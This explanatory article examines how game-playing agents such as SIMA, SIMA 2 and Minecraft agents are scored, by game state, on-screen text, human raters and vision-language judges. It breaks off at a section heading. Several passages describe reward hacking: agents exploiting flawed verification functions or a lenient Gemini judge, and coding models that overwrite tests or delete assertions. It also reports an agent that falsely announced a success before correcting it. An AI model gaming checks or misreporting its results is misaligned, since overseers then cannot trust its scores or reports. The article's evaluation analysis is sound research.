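Researchers usually can't read a commercial game's internal state, and even if they could, it wouldn't always show whether an agent had followed an instruction. For example, no variable in a game records whether a pile of rocks marks a spot. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* also gives the example "see if you can jump over this chasm". An agent that jumps and falls in has arguably followed this instruction, since it has found out whether it can make the jump.

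Commercial games are also hard to restart from the same point. The Standardised Test Suite depended on a simulator that could restore a scene exactly, which commercial games aren't designed to do. The SIMA team collected saved games from expert players and wrote scripts to start each game, get through its main menu and load a save. This was slow, and every copy of a game needed its own graphics processor. The games also keep running while the agent computes its next action. Probably for these reasons, the team ran each task only once per trained agent in the commercial games, but several times in the research environments.

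The team tested the agent without loading the game by showing it a still image with an instruction such as "jump" and checking whether it chose a valid action. The results didn't reliably predict success on longer tasks, and neither did action log-probability, as in the Playhouse.

### Game state, on-screen text and human judges

In his talk *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents*, Marino (2024) described a SIMA task as a starting state, an instruction and a success criterion. He gave one example of each kind of criterion.

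| Source of the verdict | Where the team used it | Marino's example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game state | Research environments | A marker's height is above zero | Needs access to the state |
| On-screen text | No Man's Sky and Valheim | The text reads "raspberries" | Covers only events that the game announces in text |
| Human judges | Commercial games | The agent is upstairs | Slow and expensive |

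Game state is the most reliable way to judge success, and the team used it to make some tasks stricter. If the instruction is "lift the green cube" and the room also contains a red cube and a blue one, an agent that ignores colour will eventually succeed by lifting one cube after another. In many of the research tasks, interacting with a distractor object ends the episode as a failure, so this agent would pass only a third of the time. Other tasks interrupt the agent with a new instruction to test whether it switches.

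Under the distractor rule, an agent that grabs the red cube fails even if it notices its mistake and puts the cube down. This seems reasonable for testing whether the agent understood "green", but it is harsh as a measure of usefulness, because most people would forgive a mistake corrected within a second.

For No Man's Sky and Valheim, the team used optical character recognition, software that reads text in an image. Both games display messages when a player collects a resource or enters certain areas. A script can mark "collect raspberries" as completed when the right word appears, sometimes after also checking which keys the agent pressed. The method takes few resources and avoids disagreement between judges.

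But the script only detects whether the words appeared. If a game displayed the same word for looking at a bush as for picking its fruit, the check would pass an agent that picked nothing. The message also appears whether the agent went straight to the bush or came across it while running around. DeepMind tightened these checks in 2025, and the original SIMA scored lower on the revised suite, though that suite also had harder tasks. Games with little on-screen text allow very few checks of this kind.

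Some later projects have avoided screen text by choosing or building games whose state they can read. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, argue that text recognition and model judges add noise, and they score 170 tasks in 34 browser games from the games' own variables. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, divided 75 missions from Grand Theft Auto V into stages and rebuilt many of them in Babylon.js, a 3D engine, so that a script can check the outcome. The rebuilt world has a different layout and by default pauses while the agent thinks, so its scores don't transfer directly to the original game. Neither approach would help score the pile of rocks, because someone would still have to write the rule for what counts as a pile.

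### Five judges and a list of verbs

For everything else, the SIMA team showed videos of the agent to people who had played that game for at least 16 hours. Typically, five of them rated each video. Experience matters because a newcomer to No Man's Sky, for example, may not recognise the analysis visor (a scanning tool) or know whether the agent has just used it.

Five ratings can remove a lot of random error. If each judge is right 90% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the Playhouse annotators, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. If a pass required all five judges to agree, however, only 59% of true successes would pass. Extra judges don't help with errors they share, such as those caused by an ambiguous instruction or a bad rule in their guidelines.

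The team chose the tasks for human judges by combining a list of common English verbs with verbs that came up during play and agent testing. Each task consists of a saved game and an instruction. The instructions range from "turn left" to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay". Including the automatically scored tasks, the suite has 1,485 tasks in seven environments, grouped into nine skill categories such as navigation and resource gathering.

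Starting from verbs makes it harder for a team to test only what its agent already does well. But the verbs people use most in English aren't necessarily the ones they would use with a game-playing assistant, and instructions with the same verb can differ a lot in difficulty. "Look up" takes one mouse movement, while "look at a planet" can require steering a spaceship.

Some tasks also use verbs that don't suit SIMA, such as "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing". SIMA couldn't speak or write, so a judge could confirm at most that it had brought up both costs on the screen. A person who asked for a comparison would presumably want to be told which item cost less.

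### Failing an agent for what it did first

The team told judges to fail an agent that performed irrelevant actions first, even if it then completed the task. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes a similar rule for the Playhouse test suite, where annotators marked a continuation as a failure if the agent failed before it succeeded. SIMA's rule is broader because an action can be irrelevant without being a failed attempt at the task.

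Such a rule makes sense because a judge who looks only for the result will pass an agent that succeeds by accident. The distractor rule guards against the same problem, but under that rule the designers decide in advance which objects are wrong. In a commercial game, the judge has to decide what is irrelevant while watching.

The team asked experienced human players to do some of the tasks, and some of them also failed under this rule. One player, told to "recharge the mining beam", began by opening and using the starship menu. Another, told to "mine oxygen", scanned the area and then entered analysis mode. The team describes both as apparently unnecessary behaviour.

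The person giving the instruction probably would not agree, at least about the oxygen. The game's own guide, reproduced in the No Man's Sky Wiki's *Survival Basics*, advises players to find oxygen-rich plants with the scanner and adds that the analysis visor reveals plants' bonus materials, which often include oxygen. The game's description of the resource, quoted in the No Man's Sky Wiki's *Oxygen*, also recommends the visor for finding other supplies. The judges may still have had a point, because the first scan may already have found a suitable plant. Even so, someone who wanted oxygen probably would not have minded if the player took a few extra seconds to look for it.

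It is less clear why the player opened the starship menu. According to the guide, the mining beam runs on carbon-based fuel, and players switch between their suit's and their ship's inventory in one menu. The player may have been looking for carbon in the ship or may have opened the wrong page. Either way, the beam ended up charged, and the detour probably did no harm.

Other detours do matter. If a player says "feed the creature" and the agent shoots at it before offering food, or uses up the last of the carbon on the way, the player could reasonably call that a failure. Under SIMA's rule, an agent that opens the wrong menu for two seconds also fails. BASALT's judges answered separate questions about whether a player had built the waterfall and whether it had harmed the village. SIMA's judges could similarly have recorded whether the agent finished, whether it took a detour and whether the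 detour did any damage, so that readers could apply their own standard.

The rule also makes scoring inconsistent within a single game. A text check passes an agent whatever it did before the message appeared, while a strict judge may fail it for those earlier actions. If an agent completes half its tasks but does something irrelevant first in two-fifths of those, it would score 50% under a simple text check and 30% under the judges. The overall scores for No Man's Sky and Valheim combine the two methods, so they depend partly on how many tasks of each kind the team wrote.

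The players in the human comparison had also taken part in the team's data collection, so SIMA may have learned some of these detours by imitation. Playhouse agents could learn people's idea of "near" in the same way.

### An agent that never receives the instruction

The strictness rule makes accidental success less likely, but an agent can also do the right thing immediately without using the instruction. In the SIMA team's scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent that always cuts the carrot scores 100% if the scene only ever comes with the instruction "cut the carrot on the cutting board". If the scene comes equally often with that instruction and three others, such as "pick up the knife", the same agent scores 25%.

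To find out how much its tasks depended on the instructions, the SIMA team trained and tested a separate agent without any language. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes this agent's behaviour as appropriate but aimless. For example, it might gather resources, which players do often, when the task was to walk somewhere.

Averaged over the seven environments, the no-language agent reached just over 30% of the performance of agents trained on a single environment, while SIMA reached about 165%. The difference in every environment was too large to plausibly be due to chance. Marino noted that the environments depended on language to varying degrees.

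Tests used in robotics research can fail this check badly. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained robot-control models with and without instructions and tested them on two collections of simulated tasks, RoboCasa and LIBERO.

| Test | With instructions | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% | 3.2 points |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | −0.8 points |
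| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 7.6 points |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 87.6 points |

In LIBERO Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a model can tell from the picture what to do. LIBERO Goal uses the same scene for ten different tasks, so the model needs the instruction to know which one to do. The model scores almost the same on both when given instructions, but only the LIBERO Goal score is evidence that it follows them.

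### Humans 60%, SIMA 34%, no language 11%

The team compared SIMA with people on an additional set of No Man's Sky tasks, from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". Human players succeeded 60% of the time, SIMA 34% and the no-language agent 11%. The same judges rated all three under the same rules, and the team didn't tell them that some videos showed people. This should have kept them from judging people more leniently, although a judge might still have guessed that a player was human from the camera movement.

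Experienced players scored 60%, partly because some of them failed for taking detours and judges disagreed about the more ambiguous tasks. Even a perfect player might not reach 100%, so SIMA's 34% is better compared with the human score, which puts it at 57% of the human level.

The no-language score changes that reading. If aimless behaviour is enough for 11%, SIMA is 23 points above it and people are 49 points above it. SIMA then covers 47% of the distance from aimless play to human play:

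(34 − 11) ÷ (60 − 11) = 0.47.

These tasks also seem easier to pass without language than the full suite. The no-language agent earned about a third of SIMA's score on them, compared with less than a fifth on average across the environments. Still, a 23-point gain is far more convincing than the 3-point gain on RoboCasa, even though the RoboCasa model succeeded more often.

### Limits of subtracting the baseline

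The 23% left after subtracting the no-language baseline is not an exact measure of how often SIMA used the instruction. The no-language agent may pass "walk forward" because it usually walks forward anyway, while SIMA passes because it was told to. Subtracting the baseline then removes SIMA's success, even though SIMA used the instruction.

SIMA succeeded where the no-language agent failed on between 23% and 34% of all tasks. The figure is 23% if SIMA also passed every task that the no-language agent passed, and 34% if they passed none of the same tasks. Publishing the results for each task would narrow this range, though with only one attempt per task, some of the overlap would be luck.

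The two agents differ in their training as well as in the instruction. SIMA learned from recordings with language and the no-language agent from recordings without it, so SIMA may have become better at steering or using menus as well as at following requests. The team also trained SIMA three times but the no-language agent only once.

The SIMA team trained a separate agent without language, but another option is to give the finished agent an empty instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) did this with several robot-control models. On LIBERO Object, the model π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time with an empty prompt and 91.0% with the real one. Lian and colleagues' model, trained without language from the start, scored 99.6% on the same collection. The models differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that an agent trained with instructions may behave strangely without one,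 which would make the tasks look more dependent on language than they are. Training a separate agent is the better test of the tasks, while an empty prompt reveals more about what a particular agent does by default.

Strict judging also affects the baseline. An aimless agent that happens to walk to the ship fails "go to your ship" if it gathered carbon first. More lenient judges would probably have given the no-language agent more than 11%, but they would also have raised the other two scores, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

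Even a large gap between scores with and without language doesn't establish that an agent understands what it reads. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 attempts when it was instructed not to do it. It had apparently learned to use the words as a label for which task to perform. Subtracting a no-language score would count this as a gain from the instruction, even though the model did what it was told not to do.

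A more direct test keeps the starting state the same, changes the instruction and records what the agent does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports such a test on LIBERO. When the instruction was changed, a robot-control model carried out the new instruction in 28% of episodes, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and did neither in 42%. An ordinary success rate would count the last two groups together as failures, although doing the wrong task competently is a different fault from doing nothing useful.

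The SIMA team could run this test in No Man's Sky with its existing saved games and judges. It would load the same save several times, giving the agent a different instruction each time, then show judges each video with the full list of instructions and ask which one, if any, the agent had followed. If the agent always gathered resources, the judges would give the same answer for every video.

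## SIMA 2: stricter checks and a Gemini model as reward function

DeepMind announced SIMA's successor in November 2025 and published the technical report, *SIMA 2*, a month later. The team built the new agent by further training Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster Gemini models, on recorded play. The agent still sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, but it can also talk. When a user asked what some egg-shaped objects in No Man's Sky were made of, the agent walked over, read the on-screen text and replied that they were plants containing carbon. It can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous. Its main success rates cover only physical tasks, so they don't measure these conversational abilities.

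As in SIMA, the team judged success by game state, on-screen text and five human raters per video, but it wrote many more automatically scored tasks and made the automatic checks stricter.

### Stricter automatic checks

The rule that on-screen text must persist for several seconds targets agents that flick through menus. To pass "open the map", an agent now has to stop at the map, which suggests that it meant to open it. The rule works for menus because the agent controls how long they stay open. It helps little with a message such as "raspberries", which the game removes by itself whether the agent found the fruit deliberately or by accident. An agent that opens the map by accident and then stands idle would still pass.

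In some tasks, the limit on actions after completion prevents a similar false pass. An agent told to "equip the hammer" can no longer pass by cycling through all its tools and briefly holding the hammer. Some of SIMA 2's training examples ended with steps in which the agent did nothing, so part of its lead over SIMA on these tasks may come from having learned to stop rather than from finding the hammer more often.

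The team also added many chained tasks, in which the agent receives each instruction after completing the previous one and passes only if it completes them all. Chains make lucky passes rare. An agent that passes each step by accident 20% of the time completes three in a row only 0.8% of the time, while one that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the chain 73% of the time. An agent also fails if it completes a step but leaves itself stuck, for example in a menu it can't close. But an agent that completes three steps out of four scores the same as one that completes none.

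SIMA scores lower on this suite than on the original one, and DeepMind says in its announcement of *SIMA 2* that it compares both agents on the new tests. SIMA's earlier 34% in No Man's Sky therefore can't be compared with SIMA 2's results. The team could have separated the effect of the stricter checks from that of the harder tasks by scoring the same set of SIMA's episodes under both the old and the new rules. This would also have shown how many of the original passes were accidental.

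### Twice SIMA's success rate

In the games and research environments used in training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA on both human-rated and automatically checked tasks. It came close to human players at interacting with things and handling objects, but was further behind at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, usually requires crouching, approaching from downwind and attacking quickly, and a deer that escapes is hard to catch.

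The team also tested Gemini models without any training on game actions. Even after considerable work on their prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded on the automatic tasks 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, which suggests that general knowledge about games is not enough to pass them.

These models are a poor substitute for a no-language baseline, though, because they could barely control a character. SIMA's no-language agent could control one well enough to pass some tasks by accident. *SIMA 2* doesn't report a no-language agent, so although the stricter checks should reduce accidental passes, we don't know how many remain.

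One demonstration suggests that the new agent uses its instructions. A user told the agent, which Gemini Pro was directing, to do the opposite of every instruction that followed. It then went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. An agent that only did what was usual in the scene would be unlikely to do this, although a demonstration can't show how often it works.

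### Human players with and without a time limit

For a human baseline, the team recorded players who already knew the games from helping to collect the training data. The players had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time, mainly because they weren't paying attention at the start, the equipment lagged, or they had trouble working the controls as fluidly as the agent. The team therefore reported human success both with and without the time limits.

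The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose people succeed 70% of the time with the limits and 85% without them, while an agent scores 65%. The agent then reaches 93% of the human score with the limits, but only 76% of the score without them. For most instructions, the untimed score better reflects whether a person can do the task, since somebody who asks a friend to open the inventory won't mind waiting five seconds. But using that score favours the people, because the agent still had to meet the limits. It would have been fairer to give the agent extra time too.

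People had another advantage in chained tasks because they saw all the steps at the start and could plan ahead, while the agent saw only the current step.

### Two games outside the training set

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games held out of its training: ASKA, a Viking survival game available only since June 2024, and Minecraft, using 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks with 15 starting configurations each. SIMA 2 outscored SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA completed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50.

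The figure of 26 describes the range of tasks SIMA 2 can sometimes do, not how reliably it does them. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a task type to count, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 54% chance of getting credit for it, and one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 79% chance.

Comparable humans were hard to find because newcomers learn the basic mechanics and the layout of the world within two or three tasks. The team therefore recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these two, gave them written instructions about the controls and mechanics, and measured their first attempts. These players succeeded roughly 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

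Those percentages match three successes out of 16 and eight out of 25. If the results come from one attempt per task, the true rates could plausibly be between 4% and 46% for MineDojo and between 15% and 54% for ASKA. The team suggests that SIMA 2's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the games. That may be right, but the human sample is too small to show how close it is.

SIMA 2 also started with more information about Minecraft than these players did. It had never trained on playing the game, but Gemini had learned a lot about it from other sources. ASKA is a better test in this respect because less material about it existed.

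*SIMA 2* warns against reading too much into direct comparisons with humans. People more often failed because they ran out of time, and agents because they explored badly. The same success rate can therefore reflect different abilities, and a longer time limit would probably raise the human score more than the agent's.

### Why the human-rated tasks matter

After training SIMA 2 on recorded play, the team used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could verify. Each task had a saved game, an instruction and a scripted check called a verification function. Contractors wrote tasks by exploring from random points in the games and suggesting things to do nearby. The team found more by running the verification functions over recordings of human play and pairing each moment of success with a nearby starting point. It removed tasks that people couldn't finish in time.

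The automatic tests also use code to detect success, so they may share the flaws of the checks used in training. Suppose a function for "gather wood" passes an episode when the word "wood" appears, and the word also appears in a shop menu. Reinforcement learning could teach the agent to open the shop. If the test uses the same check, the agent's score will rise although it has gathered nothing. The team started its tests from saved games that were not in the training data, but that doesn't fix a faulty check.

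Language models have learned to exploit checks of this kind. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes coding models that overwrite tests or delete the assertions in them to get a passing score. It also finds a subtler exploit in reasoning tasks, where models give answers that satisfy the verifier without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

Human raters are a useful safeguard because they can see that the agent is standing in a shop. The team used them for tasks whose success is hard to detect with code. These were also the hardest tasks to reward through reinforcement learning with verification functions, yet SIMA 2 still succeeded at them about twice as often as SIMA. If it had mainly learned to exploit the functions, its gain should have been much larger on the automatic tests, a pattern like that of the Playhouse agents trained on scripted checks.

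But the comparison with SIMA can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the underlying model and the training data also changed. Suppose SIMA scores 30% on both automatically scored and human-scored tasks, and replacing it with a Gemini agent trained on recordings raises both scores to 55%. If reinforcement learning then adds ten points to the automatic score and nothing to the human one, the final scores are 65% and 55%. Both are about twice SIMA's, even though reinforcement learning raised only the automatic score.

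Comparing the agent before and after reinforcement learning, on both kinds of task, would detect this. The team published such a comparison for coding, mathematics and science questions, to check how much of Gemini's general ability the agent had kept, but not for the games. Raters could also watch a sample of the episodes that passed the automatic checks and count the false passes.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

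Writing verification functions for every new game takes a lot of work, so the team also tried training SIMA 2 without them. One Gemini model uses the current state of the game to propose an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. SIMA 2 tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The next version of the agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

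The judge scores each video against a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it went about it directly, without unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the rubric's wording until Gemini's scores agreed with human choices between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. They counted a score of 50 or more as a success.

Pairwise choices can test whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but not whether 50 is the right pass mark. If people prefer attempt A to attempt B, scores of 60 and 40, 90 and 70, or 30 and 10 would all match their preference, but the number of successes would be one, two or zero respectively. The team also collected yes-or-no verdicts from human raters, which would be a better test of the pass mark.

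Because one number covers both completion and directness, a failed attempt can also score higher than a successful one. An agent told to sleep in the shelter might walk straight there but stop outside. Depending on how the judge weighs the two qualities, this agent could score above 50, while one that slept after a long detour might not.

A judge tuned on a small dataset may also do worse on other material. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a language-model judge on 15 software repositories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. That is 12 of 15 repositories and 28 of 54, so the judge would have agreed on 16 of the 39 outside the tuning set, or 41%. SIMA 2's judge may have held up better, but *SIMA 2* doesn't report its agreement on new attempts, which is the figure that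 matters.

Video games can be especially hard for such judges. Schmid and Frosio found that vision-language models often struggled with basic questions about racing games, and saw similar behaviour in other genres (*VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, 2026). They attribute this to the variety of game worlds and to physics that differs from the real world's.

### From under a quarter of the ASKA tasks to all of them

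To test whether the agent could improve from this feedback, the team first replaced the task-setting model with a fixed list of ASKA tasks, including "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire", "Go closer to the rain collector" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score was also higher than that of recordings by people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

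Gemini gave all these scores, including those for the human recordings. The agent had trained to get high scores from Gemini, so, as with any learned judge, a rising score could mean that the agent was getting better at the tasks, learning what the judge wrongly accepts, or both.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on a task called Assemble-Nut, with another vision-language judge's yes-or-no verdicts as its reward. The judge often marked the task as complete before the agent had finished. The agent's rewards rose during training, but it never learned to do the task. The researchers knew this because the environment also supplied the true reward, which they kept from the agent.

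False passes do the most damage early in training, when the agent fails most of the time. If the agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts and the judge is right 90% of the time, half of the attempts the agent learns to repeat will be failures.

The agent's lead over experienced players is also hard to interpret. The rubric penalizes unnecessary actions, and the agent practised under it, but the players did not. People tend to look around, and SIMA's human judges failed some human players for similar detours. SIMA 2 may have learned to complete the tasks better than these players, or only to make fewer unnecessary movements.

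A score above 50 on every task also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent usually succeeds. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, an agent that scores 90 on half of its attempts and 20 on the other half will average 55.

### Progress through the game

Another experiment gives better evidence of real learning. The team restored the task-setting model and prompted it to focus on skills needed to advance in ASKA, such as gathering, crafting and building. The model had access to the agent's scores, so it could set more practice on tasks where the agent did badly. Much of the practice involved the crafting menu, which works quite differently from those in the training games.

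Researchers then gave the trained agent instructions by hand and watched how far it got through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to collect and build. It built a shelter within an hour. Neither SIMA nor SIMA 2 without the extra practice got nearly as far.

This result is based on progress through the game, not on Gemini's rating of a video. A judge can wrongly pass an agent that is just standing in front of a shelter, but the agent can't advance through the game that way, because later steps require the materials and tools from earlier ones. The improvement must therefore include some real skill at gathering and crafting.

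But the test gives little evidence about how accurate the fixed-task scores were, because it used an agent trained on different tasks and didn't test most of the skills on the fixed list. An agent could learn to build a shelter and still receive a pass for the rain collector after stopping short of it.

The person giving the instructions also contributed by deciding what to do next, and could break a difficult step into smaller ones or repeat an instruction after a failure. If they knew which agent they were directing, they may have adapted to it, as Playhouse setters did. A fixed list of instructions would reduce this influence, and repeated runs would show whether the agent could build the shelter reliably.

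It also isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the judge. The trained agent had practised in ASKA, unlike the agents it beat. The team could train another copy on the same attempts without Gemini's scores, or with the scores shuffled between attempts. If that copy improved as much, practice alone would explain the gain.

### How to check the judge

DeepMind wrote automatic checks for ASKA to measure how SIMA 2 performed before the extra training. To find out whether the fixed-task scores are right, it could run these checks on every later version of the agent and compare the results with Gemini's scores. A check based on on-screen text would suit "Open the workshop hut menu", but people would have to judge whether the agent had moved closer to the rain collector.

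The most convincing test would show human raters mixed videos of the original agent, each later version and the experienced players, without telling them which was which. If people passed the final agent about as often as Gemini did, there would be little reason to doubt the improvement. If the human scores stopped rising while Gemini's kept rising, the agent would probably have started exploiting flaws in Gemini's judging.

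Raters would need to examine each version separately, but the samples could be fairly small. If raters rejected 10 out of 100 videos that Gemini had passed, the true share of false passes would probably lie between 5% and 18%. Raters should also watch some of the videos that Gemini failed, in case it had rejected good attempts.

Other projects have tried to make the judge harder to fool. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its visual interface, describes ZeroGUI, which queries its judge several times and accepts an attempt only if every answer is yes. If a judge passes 10% of failures, requiring three independent yes answers would reduce that to 0.1%. But the same model watching the same video will often repeat its mistake, so the real improvement is likely to be smaller. WebRL trains its judge on the agent's current behaviour, much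 as the Playhouse team collected new human marks for its tower builder. The survey still describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open challenge.

### Self-improvement in generated worlds

The team repeated the training in worlds made by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates an interactive 3D scene from a description or an image. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It hadn't practised in natural scenes, but its scores also rose on most tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

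The natural scenes make it unlikely that the agent had only memorised particular streets and shops. But Gemini judged both sets of tasks, and it could make the same mistake in a candy store and a forest. For example, if it passes an agent for facing an object from a distance, the agent could learn to stop early and score well in both places. The Playhouse reward model had the same limitation when its scores rose on new sessions.

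A script can't easily check these tasks, because Genie generates the scene directly and has no ordinary game code that records where the mushroom is. People would have to watch the videos. The need for human review is likely to grow as generated worlds improve. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a successor, announced by DeepMind in October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion.

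### SIMA 2 during 2026

DeepMind has published little new evidence about SIMA 2 since the original report. In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as the company's current agent of this kind. Moufarek and Bolton wrote that it achieves "human-like play" but gave no new scores. Their phrase is stronger than the original report supports, because the report is cautious about comparisons with humans.

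They also described a research partnership with the maker of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one universe. The research will start in an offline copy of the game, and one aim is planning over weeks, months or even years. No rater could watch a complete attempt at a task that long, so researchers would probably have to score much of it from the game's own records.

Independent tests of SIMA 2 also seem to be lacking, probably because DeepMind released it only as a preview for a small group of academics and game developers. Outside comment is easier to find. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at NYU, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and described real-time play from images alone as "hard mode".

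DeepMind has had a more striking success in Minecraft with a different kind of agent. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final monster. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. Like Voyager, they acted by writing programs and received the game's state as text, so this was not a test of SIMA 2's abilities. Faldor and colleagues note that playing from images with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

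The dragon's defeat was also much easier to score than most open-ended instructions, because the server's log records it. Nobody had to judge a video or trust the agents' reports. One agent's program announced a success that hadn't happened, and the agent corrected this two minutes later. The instructions allowed any method within the rules of survival mode, so it was clear in advance whether tactics such as jumping into the void to reset a stuck dragon were legitimate. An additional Gemini agent checked whether the agents exploited flaws in the test, and the researchers reviewed a sample of the logs. Neither check found any exploits.

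## MCU and PlaySuite: vision-language models as general judges

SIMA 2's Gemini judge mainly supplied a training signal, but two public benchmarks, Minecraft Universe (MCU) and PlaySuite, use general vision-language models to produce their main published scores. MCU covers thousands of Minecraft tasks, and PlaySuite covers thousands of games. Neither benchmark trained its judge for the task, whereas MineDojo trained MineCLIP.

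### From a video to a verdict

To get a verdict, researchers give the model the task text, still frames from the video, written criteria and an answer format. They usually request evidence as well as a score, so that a person can see how the model interpreted the frames.

MCU first appeared in 2023. A later revision uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge and shows it one frame in every 30, or one every 1.5 seconds of play. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings: task progress, action control (avoiding irrelevant actions), material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. Zheng and colleagues give it a sample rubric for "build a house". The sample criteria include whether the agent built four walls, a roof and a door, whether it noticed misaligned walls, and whether it tried anything unusual, such as an oddly shaped room. The judge then rates the agent from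 0 to 1 under each heading.

The table summarises one of their published verdicts, on an attempt to build a snow golem.

| Aspect | Evidence the judge gave | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Two stacked snow blocks with a carved pumpkin on top, but no golem | Partially |
| Action control | Unnecessary snow blocks around the structure | Barely |
| Error recognition | The agent left the pumpkin as it was when no golem appeared | Barely |
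| Creative attempts | None | None |
| Efficiency | Too much time on unnecessary blocks, and the task unfinished | Barely |
| Material usage | The right materials, used ineffectively | Partially |

The evidence gives reason to doubt this verdict. In Minecraft, two snow blocks with a carved pumpkin on top turn into a golem if the pumpkin is placed last. The agent may have placed the blocks in the wrong order, or the judge may have misread the frames, and someone would have to watch the video to find out.

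In the scoring prompt, "partially" means a score of 0.4 to 0.6, so an agent can score about 0.5 for progress without producing a golem. GROOT, one of the agents in the study, averaged 0.65 on this task. It could have reached that average by succeeding in 30% of its attempts and scoring 0.5 in the rest.

Error recognition is hard to score because an agent that makes no mistakes has nothing to correct. When GPT-4o compared two videos of agents building a pillar, it chose the better builder on error recognition because that agent had made no noticeable errors. But the prompt for rating a single video gives 0 for behaviour unrelated to a criterion, so the same agent could score zero there. Zheng and colleagues found that all their agents were weak in error recognition and creativity. Some of that weakness may come from the scoring, and a person who asks for a pillar may not want creativity.

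### 3,452 tasks and their combinations

MCU's 3,452 atomic tasks are single goals, such as "mine stone", that don't specify a tool or place. MCU collects them from earlier benchmarks, the Minecraft Wiki, the game's own data, and brainstorming with players and language models. For example, the game's data lists every item that players can craft, and each item becomes a crafting task. MCU removes duplicates and tasks too hard for people.

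GPT-4o also sets up each task by writing game commands. For "trade for an iron helmet", it gives the agent emeralds and places an armourer nearby. It then checks its own commands, and the simulator runs them to find errors. The check is meant to catch mistakes like placing only cows in a world where the agent has to hunt a sheep.

The same model therefore prepares the task, writes the criteria and grades the result. If GPT-4o has the wrong recipe for an item, it could omit an ingredient from both the task setup and the criteria, then mark the agent down for failing.

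Researchers can join atomic tasks with "and" or "or", or make a task harder by withholding the usual tools. The judge averages the scores for tasks joined by "and" and takes the higher score for tasks joined by "or". Suppose the instruction is "find a melon and mine a lodestone, or craft a wooden pickaxe", and the agent scores 0.8, 0 and 0.3 on the three parts. The first two scores average 0.4, which is higher than 0.3, so the agent gets 0.4. SIMA 2's chained tasks would give no credit for finding only the melon.

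### What "91.5% alignment" measures

To check the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected 500 trajectories of people and agents attempting 60 tasks. Twenty expert players spent an hour each comparing pairs of videos and rating individual ones. In the comparisons, the experts could prefer one video, declare a tie or call both bad for each aspect. The researchers kept the 236 pairs with a clear preference and measured how well GPT-4o predicted the preferred video. The F1 scores were 84 for task progress, 96 for action control, 86 for error recognition, 100 for creativity, 92 for efficiency and 91 for material usage. The 91.5% figure is the average of these scores, so it doesn't include the ratings of individual videos.

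Of the six criteria, task progress most closely measures whether the agent followed the instruction, and it has the lowest score. That score also varies widely between kinds of task.

| Kind of task | F1 for task progress, with written criteria | Without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 100 | 100 |
| Exploration | 100 | 100 |
| Building | 85 | 73 |
| Mining | 73 | 49 |
| Crafting | 62 | 53 |

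The written criteria clearly help, especially for mining. But random guessing would score about 50, so 62 for crafting is poor. Crafting takes place in menus full of small icons, so a judge has to read fine detail.

Leaving out ties and pairs in which both videos were bad also makes the test easier. On a hard task, both agents often fail, and a judge that passes one of them inflates the success rate. The 91.5% doesn't measure how often this happens.

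The ratings of single videos are more informative. Across 227 ratings, GPT-4o's scores for task progress had a correlation of 0.78 with people's, close to the 0.83 between two people rating the same video. However, a correlation can't show whether GPT-4o's scores are too high overall.

### How the Minecraft agents did

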